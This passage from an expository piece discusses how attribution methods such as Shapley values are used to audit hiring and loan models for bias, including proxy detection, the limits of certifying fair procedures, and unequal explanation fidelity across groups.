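| Closeness to the cutoff | 0.883 |
| Membership in a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected inputs' share of attribution | 0.265 |

The protected inputs' share of total attribution can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose the average score is 20 and the cutoff is 50. Candidate A gets +35 from merit and −8 from protected inputs, for a score of 47. Candidate B gets +2 and −8, for a score of 14. Protected inputs make up 19% of A's total attribution and 80% of B's, but only A would have been accepted without them. When few people pass the cutoff, those near it usually have large attributions for merit, so the protected share is small for the people whose outcomes protected inputs are most likely to change.

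Barach correctly concludes that a measure of bias has to account for the cutoff, but the successful measure, the size of the shift in the score, does so only indirectly. The protected inputs moved both candidates' scores by 8 points, so in a purely additive score this measure would not separate them either. It probably worked on Adult because the audited model is a logistic regression whose scores are probabilities. Raising the log-odds by 1 moves a probability from 38% to 62% near the middle of the scale, but only from 3% to 8% near the bottom.

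Anyone who has computed both scores already knows which decisions changed, so the AUC of 0.963 is also less impressive than it seems. The result on review effort is less impressive for the same reason. An auditor could list the rejections that would have become acceptances, and that list would contain all of the wrongly rejected candidates in only 0.90% of decisions. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of these candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers went by group membership.

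An auditor could check a suspected proxy, such as postcode or university, by adding it to the protected set and running the test on both the baseline and the corrected model. This would show how many applicants were rejected because of that feature before and after the correction. These experiments don't show how often commercial hiring systems rely on subtler proxies, because the "proxies" tested were mostly the protected attributes themselves and Barach trained the audited models.

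### Whether any of this can certify a fair procedure

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that methods that explain a finished model from its inputs and outputs can never certify that its procedure is fair. They mean that the model judges people by the same criteria whatever their group. Formally, among people with the same relevant characteristics $x_{\text{rel}}$, the explanations $E$ must have the same distribution in groups $a$ and $b$:

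$$P(E\mid x_{\text{rel}},a)=P(E\mid x_{\text{rel}},b)$$

They regard this as a causal claim about what would happen if someone's group were different, and hold that observed data can't establish it without causal assumptions. They think this limit is permanent, even with better explanation software.

The loan model that omits race has the formula $b-x_1-0.6x_2$, which two different programs could compute. One might subtract 0.6 times the postcode value. The other might use the postcode to guess the applicant's race, where the best linear guess is $0.6x_2$, and subtract that guess. Both programs give every applicant the same rate, so all their Shapley values are identical, and no test of inputs and outputs could show which program the lender uses.

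Very little of the barrier to detecting direct use of race remains if the auditor has the model and its training data. The auditor controls the inputs, so if changing only the race entry changes a decision, the model uses race. This test needs no assumption about how race affects anything in the world. Showing that a model never uses race directly is harder, because the auditor has to rule it out for every combination of inputs. That is possible if the formula is simple enough to read or if the model has few inputs. For example, seven yes-or-no inputs besides race give only 128 combinations to check. Testing a large neural network can find cases where it uses race, but can't prove that there are none.

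A lender with the training data can test whether postcode is a proxy for race by retraining the loan model with race included and checking whether postcode loses its weight. But the test can mislead if the data omit a relevant factor. For example, if local job losses affect repayment and differ by race but were not recorded, the retrained model's weight on race may reflect the effect of job losses.

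Someone also has to choose the relevant characteristics. Two applicants might have equal incomes but different postcodes, and attributions that differ only for postcode. If postcode is relevant, Popoola and Sheppard's condition doesn't require those attributions to match. If it isn't, and the groups live in different areas, the model fails the condition. Access to the program doesn't help with that choice. Their conclusion therefore seems right about certification, but auditors can still prove some kinds of unfairness and gather good evidence of others.

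People can also deliberately make a model's explanations misleading, which is a reason for auditors to compute their own.

### Explanations that fit some groups worse

Some explanation methods train a simple model to imitate a complex one, then explain the simple one. The imitation can be more accurate for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested four explanation methods on two kinds of model, using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. They measured fidelity, or how closely the explanation reproduces the complex model's predictions. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Giving groups more equal weight when training the explanation reduced the differences in some settings but did not eliminate them.

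They also proved that these errors can distort an auditor's estimate of the demographic parity gap. Write the explanation's output as the model's output plus an error. If $\bar\varepsilon_A$ and $\bar\varepsilon_B$ are the average errors in the two groups, then

$$\text{gap in explanation}=\text{gap in model}+(\bar\varepsilon_A-\bar\varepsilon_B)$$

The lender's model has a gap of 26 points. If an explanation is right on average for group A but overstates group B's approvals by 10 points, it shows a gap of only 16. An audit that explained the baseline accurately but made this error on the corrected model would report 10 points of improvement that never happened.

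Equal fidelity doesn't prevent this, because the errors can go in opposite directions in the two groups. Suppose an explanation matches 90% of decisions in each group, but every mistake in group A is a false approval and every mistake in group B is a false rejection. The explanation then overstates group A's approval rate by 10 points and understates group B's by 10, so it exaggerates the gap by 20 points.

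Exact Shapley values avoid this error because each person's attributions add up to the model's output minus the average. With estimated values, the auditor can check the sums separately for each group and each model. Individual attributions can still be wrong when the sum is correct, since an approximation can credit income with an effect that belongs to postcode. A related problem appeared in the hiring audit, where resetting the protected inputs raised one rejected woman's score by 38.1 points, from 28.1 to 66.3, but the three listed contributions from sex, age and race added up to only 21.5. The audit took those contributions from a linear approximation of the model, so the explanation she would have received accounted for little more than half of the change.

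### Why an input differs between groups

Even perfect attributions describe only the model and its inputs. In the linear credit score, income accounts for 16 points of the gap because group A has a higher average recorded income. The attribution would be the same whether employers underpaid group B for equal work, group B was younger, or the lender's records omitted income that group B earns from second jobs.

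Each explanation calls for a different response. Missing income is an error that the lender should fix. An age difference might justify leaving the weight on income unchanged, at least if income predicts repayment equally well in both groups. Unequal pay raises the harder question of whether a lender should compensate for what employers did. A correction that halves the weight on income would reduce income's share of the gap to 8 points in all three cases, and the attributions would not show whether it had removed an injustice or discarded useful information. To find out, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model, such as bank statements or the wages of people doing the same job.
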